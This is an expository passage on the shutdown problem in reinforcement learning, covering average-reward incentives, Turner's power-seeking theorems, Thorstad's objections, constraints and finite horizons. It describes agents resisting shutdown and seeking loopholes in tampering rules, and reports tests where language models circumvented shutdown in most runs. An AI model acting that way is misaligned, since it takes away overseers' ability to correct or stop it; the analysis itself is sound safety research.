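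Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) argues that an urgent shutdown request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Suppose work gives 1 per step if all is well and −10 if there is a fault, and the request raises the probability of a fault to $p$. The expected gain from work is then $1 - 11p$ per step, so if shutdown gives 0, the agent prefers it when $p$ exceeds 1/11. Under average reward, the agent switches abruptly at that threshold from accepting any finite loss to avoid shutdown to accepting any finite loss to bring it about.

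### Why average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown

These calculations start from a particular reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask how common the incentive is across reward functions. They prove that policies with the highest gain tend to avoid shutdown, in a precise sense of "tend".

Take any reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each state, and permute the numbers among the states in every possible way. Among the resulting reward functions $R'$, the theorem compares two counts:

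$$\#\{R' : \text{only avoiding shutdown is optimal}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : \text{only shutting down is optimal}\}.$$

The inequality must hold for every initial choice of $R$. It compares numbers of permutations and does not account for how likely a designer is to choose each one.

In an example from the paper, an agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it cannot come back. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other after one step. Including the start and the shutdown state, there are eight states.

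Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, which gives eight permutations. If the reward is in the shutdown state, shutting down is best. If it is in one of the four inner states, the best policy is to enter that state's room, where the agent can earn an average of 1, or 1/2 if the reward is in the inner state where it cannot stay. In the other three cases, the reward is in the start state or an entrance, which are transient, so every policy has a gain of 0. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better in four cases, shutting down is better in one, and the other three are ties.

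If all eight rewards are different, shutdown is best in 20% to 25% of the permutations. Shutdown must have a higher reward than each of the three inner states where the agent can stay, which happens in a quarter of the permutations, but even then alternating in the left room is sometimes better than shutting down. An agent with a discount factor close to 0 would compare only the rewards one step ahead, so it would shut down in a third of the permutations.

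The gain depends on which recurrent behaviors the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues describe each behavior by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, which is a row of the matrix $P_\pi^*$. Shutdown allows only one such behavior, while staying on usually allows many. If there are 1,000 other states where the agent could stay forever, and all rewards are different, shutdown is best in at most one in 1,001 permutations of the rewards. Rewards along the way do not affect this count, so even a very large penalty for entering a room would make no difference.

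The theorem describes where the agent ends up, not which states it passes through. A robot that tends not to stay at a given spot forever may still pause there. But the agent cannot leave shutdown, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown completely.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory to many non-optimal decision-making procedures, if changing their parameters can redirect them toward different outcomes. The share of parameter settings that favor seeking power grows with the amount of power at stake.

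### How much the theorem predicts

Turner and colleagues limit their theorem to optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent observes the full state. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and agents usually observe only part of the real world. Irregular randomness can also break the symmetries used in the proof. They add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the permutations are not equally likely in practice. They conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

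Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a stronger objection to the counting. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theory implies that most permutations favor entering it. Either designers can lure most agents into Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states does little to predict behavior.

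Thorstad also points out that an agent maximizes its own reward function, not permutations of it. If shutdown has a reward of 3 and no other state has a reward above 2, the agent shuts down, no matter how many permutations would favor something else. And if someone prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, that doesn't mean they could easily have had the opposite preference.

These objections make the theorem a poor basis for estimating how many real agents would resist shutdown, but they do not affect the calculation at the start of this section. If the reward is higher for working than for being off, a gain-maximizing agent resists shutdown whenever resisting permanently improves its chances of working.

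*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a general version of the claim that power is useful for many goals, but notes that an agent often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. The claim is a better guide when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Trained systems may not maximize any criterion of this kind. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimize reward. It also describes work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that extends the analysis to learned goals. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that leads to the best behavior in training. If one such goal favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping the rewards it assigns to shutdown and to a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely goal that favors staying on. This holds if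 the discount factor is close enough to 1.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, although it has never seen one.

The same paper discusses tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 language models that asking for the next math problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The wording of the instructions therefore strongly affected the behavior, but the tests do not show that any of these models was maximizing long-run reward.

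### Comparing the objectives

One way to compare objectives is to ask how much immediate reward an agent would give up to avoid a loss or obtain an improvement. The table does this for four cases, at one step per second:

- an early disaster, which is a one-time loss of 1,000,000 at the start
- a trap, which loses 1 per step forever
- a late disaster, which is the same one-time loss after nine years
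- a tiny improvement of $10^{-9}$ per step forever

| Objective | Early disaster | Trap | Late disaster | Tiny improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | indifferent | any finite amount | indifferent | any finite amount |
| Bias or Blackwell optimality | up to 1,000,000 | any finite amount | up to 1,000,000 | any finite amount |
| Discounting, factor 0.999999 | up to 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 | almost nothing | up to 0.001 |
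| Total reward over ten years | up to 1,000,000 | up to about 320 million | up to 1,000,000 | up to about 0.3 |
| Gain, with a limit on the probability of disaster | any finite amount if needed to meet the limit | any finite amount | any finite amount if needed to meet the limit | any finite amount that does not count as a disaster |

The last column shows why bias and Blackwell optimality are not enough. Under either criterion, a loss of 1,000,000 is worth taking for an improvement that needs $10^{15}$ steps to make up for it. Discounting avoids this mistake but ignores the late disaster. The ten-year total gives sensible answers in all four cases if the machine runs for ten years, but it ignores everything after that. The limit on the probability of disaster works equally well for early and late disasters, but only for those the designer has defined.

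### Average reward with constraints

Average reward makes most sense for a system that runs for a very long time and can recover from almost any mistake. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives process control as an example of a system with no clear endpoint. A chemical plant may lose some output in its first week, but the loss is small compared with decades of production. With average reward, the designer also doesn't have to choose a discount factor. In a test by Dewanto and Gallagher, Q-learning converged more slowly with higher discount factors and found worse policies with lower ones.

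Constraints can then cover the few things the plant must never do. A limit on the probability of an explosion applies equally in the first year and the thirtieth, and the designer does not have to decide how much output an explosion is worth. Reinhardt and colleagues describe enforcing a strict rule by giving any forbidden combination of state and action an infinite cost. An acceptable policy then exists only from states where the agent can avoid all forbidden combinations forever.

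A designer could use such a rule to forbid tampering with the off switch, and the agent would then comply even though resisting would raise its gain from 0.5 to 0.6. But Soares and colleagues object to adding penalties to an agent that still benefits from resisting, because it has an incentive to look for methods that the definition of tampering does not cover. Average reward makes this problem worse, since the agent would accept any finite loss of reward in exchange for a loophole that permanently lowers the chance of shutdown. Constraints are therefore most convincing when the designer can list every dangerous action, which may be possible for a valve controller but hardly for an agent with broad access to the world.

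### A finite horizon

Every real machine has a finite life, and an agent with a finite horizon weighs losses against improvements over that life. In the original shutdown example, an agent with a horizon of $N$ steps resists only if the loss $K$ is less than $0.1N$. With a one-day horizon of 86,400 steps, it would not accept a loss of more than 8,640. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's related result that patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its shutdown button.

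Discounting can represent a finite life of random length. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a process with one step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The matching discount factor is about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of about 56 years. The horizon is far longer than 20 years because the model assumes a constant risk of failure and so includes some very long lives. If the owner will certainly retire a machine after 20 years, a fixed horizon is more accurate.

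Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate if the end of the process depends on the agent's states or actions. If the discount factor represents the risk that someone switches the agent off, the agent cannot change that risk in the model. If it can resist in reality, the designer has to include shutdown as a state, which brings back the incentive to resist.

The horizon should also end at a fixed date, whether or not the agent is still on, so that the agent cannot collect more reward by extending it. Thorstad discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one grid world, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while a neutral one chooses between the two lengths at random. Neutrality removes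 one reason to resist shutdown, but the agent can miss out on any number of coins when a longer run is much better.

A finite horizon has drawbacks too. The best policy generally depends on the number of steps left, as in Dewanto and Gallagher's example of a basketball player who should try a shot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. More seriously, the agent ignores harm that comes after the horizon, such as a slow leak that poisons the ground a year after the plant closes. Reinhardt and colleagues describe a common remedy in model predictive control, which is to add a terminal cost that depends on the state at the end of the plan. But the designer has to estimate this cost, and an error could cause the agent to ignore late harm again.

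When an agent's designer cannot list every possible disaster, total reward over the agent's service life, with a terminal cost, seems a better objective than average reward with constraints. The total counts an unexpected early loss in full as long as the reward function includes it, whereas average reward with constraints ignores any finite loss that the constraints do not cover.

### What deployed agents maximize

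It is unclear whether any deployed agent was trained to maximize average reward. Kazemi and colleagues note that much of reinforcement learning's success has come in episodic tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by their average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, so even research that scores agents by average reward may not train them to maximize it.

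*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that few cases meet its standard for evidence of production use, because many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. In the deployments it accepts, learning improves a narrow part of an existing system. Meta, for example, uses learning to tune the parameters of a bidding controller and deploys only the tuned controller.

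Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, add that agents typically stop learning once deployed. Such an agent then follows a fixed policy, whatever criterion was used to train it.
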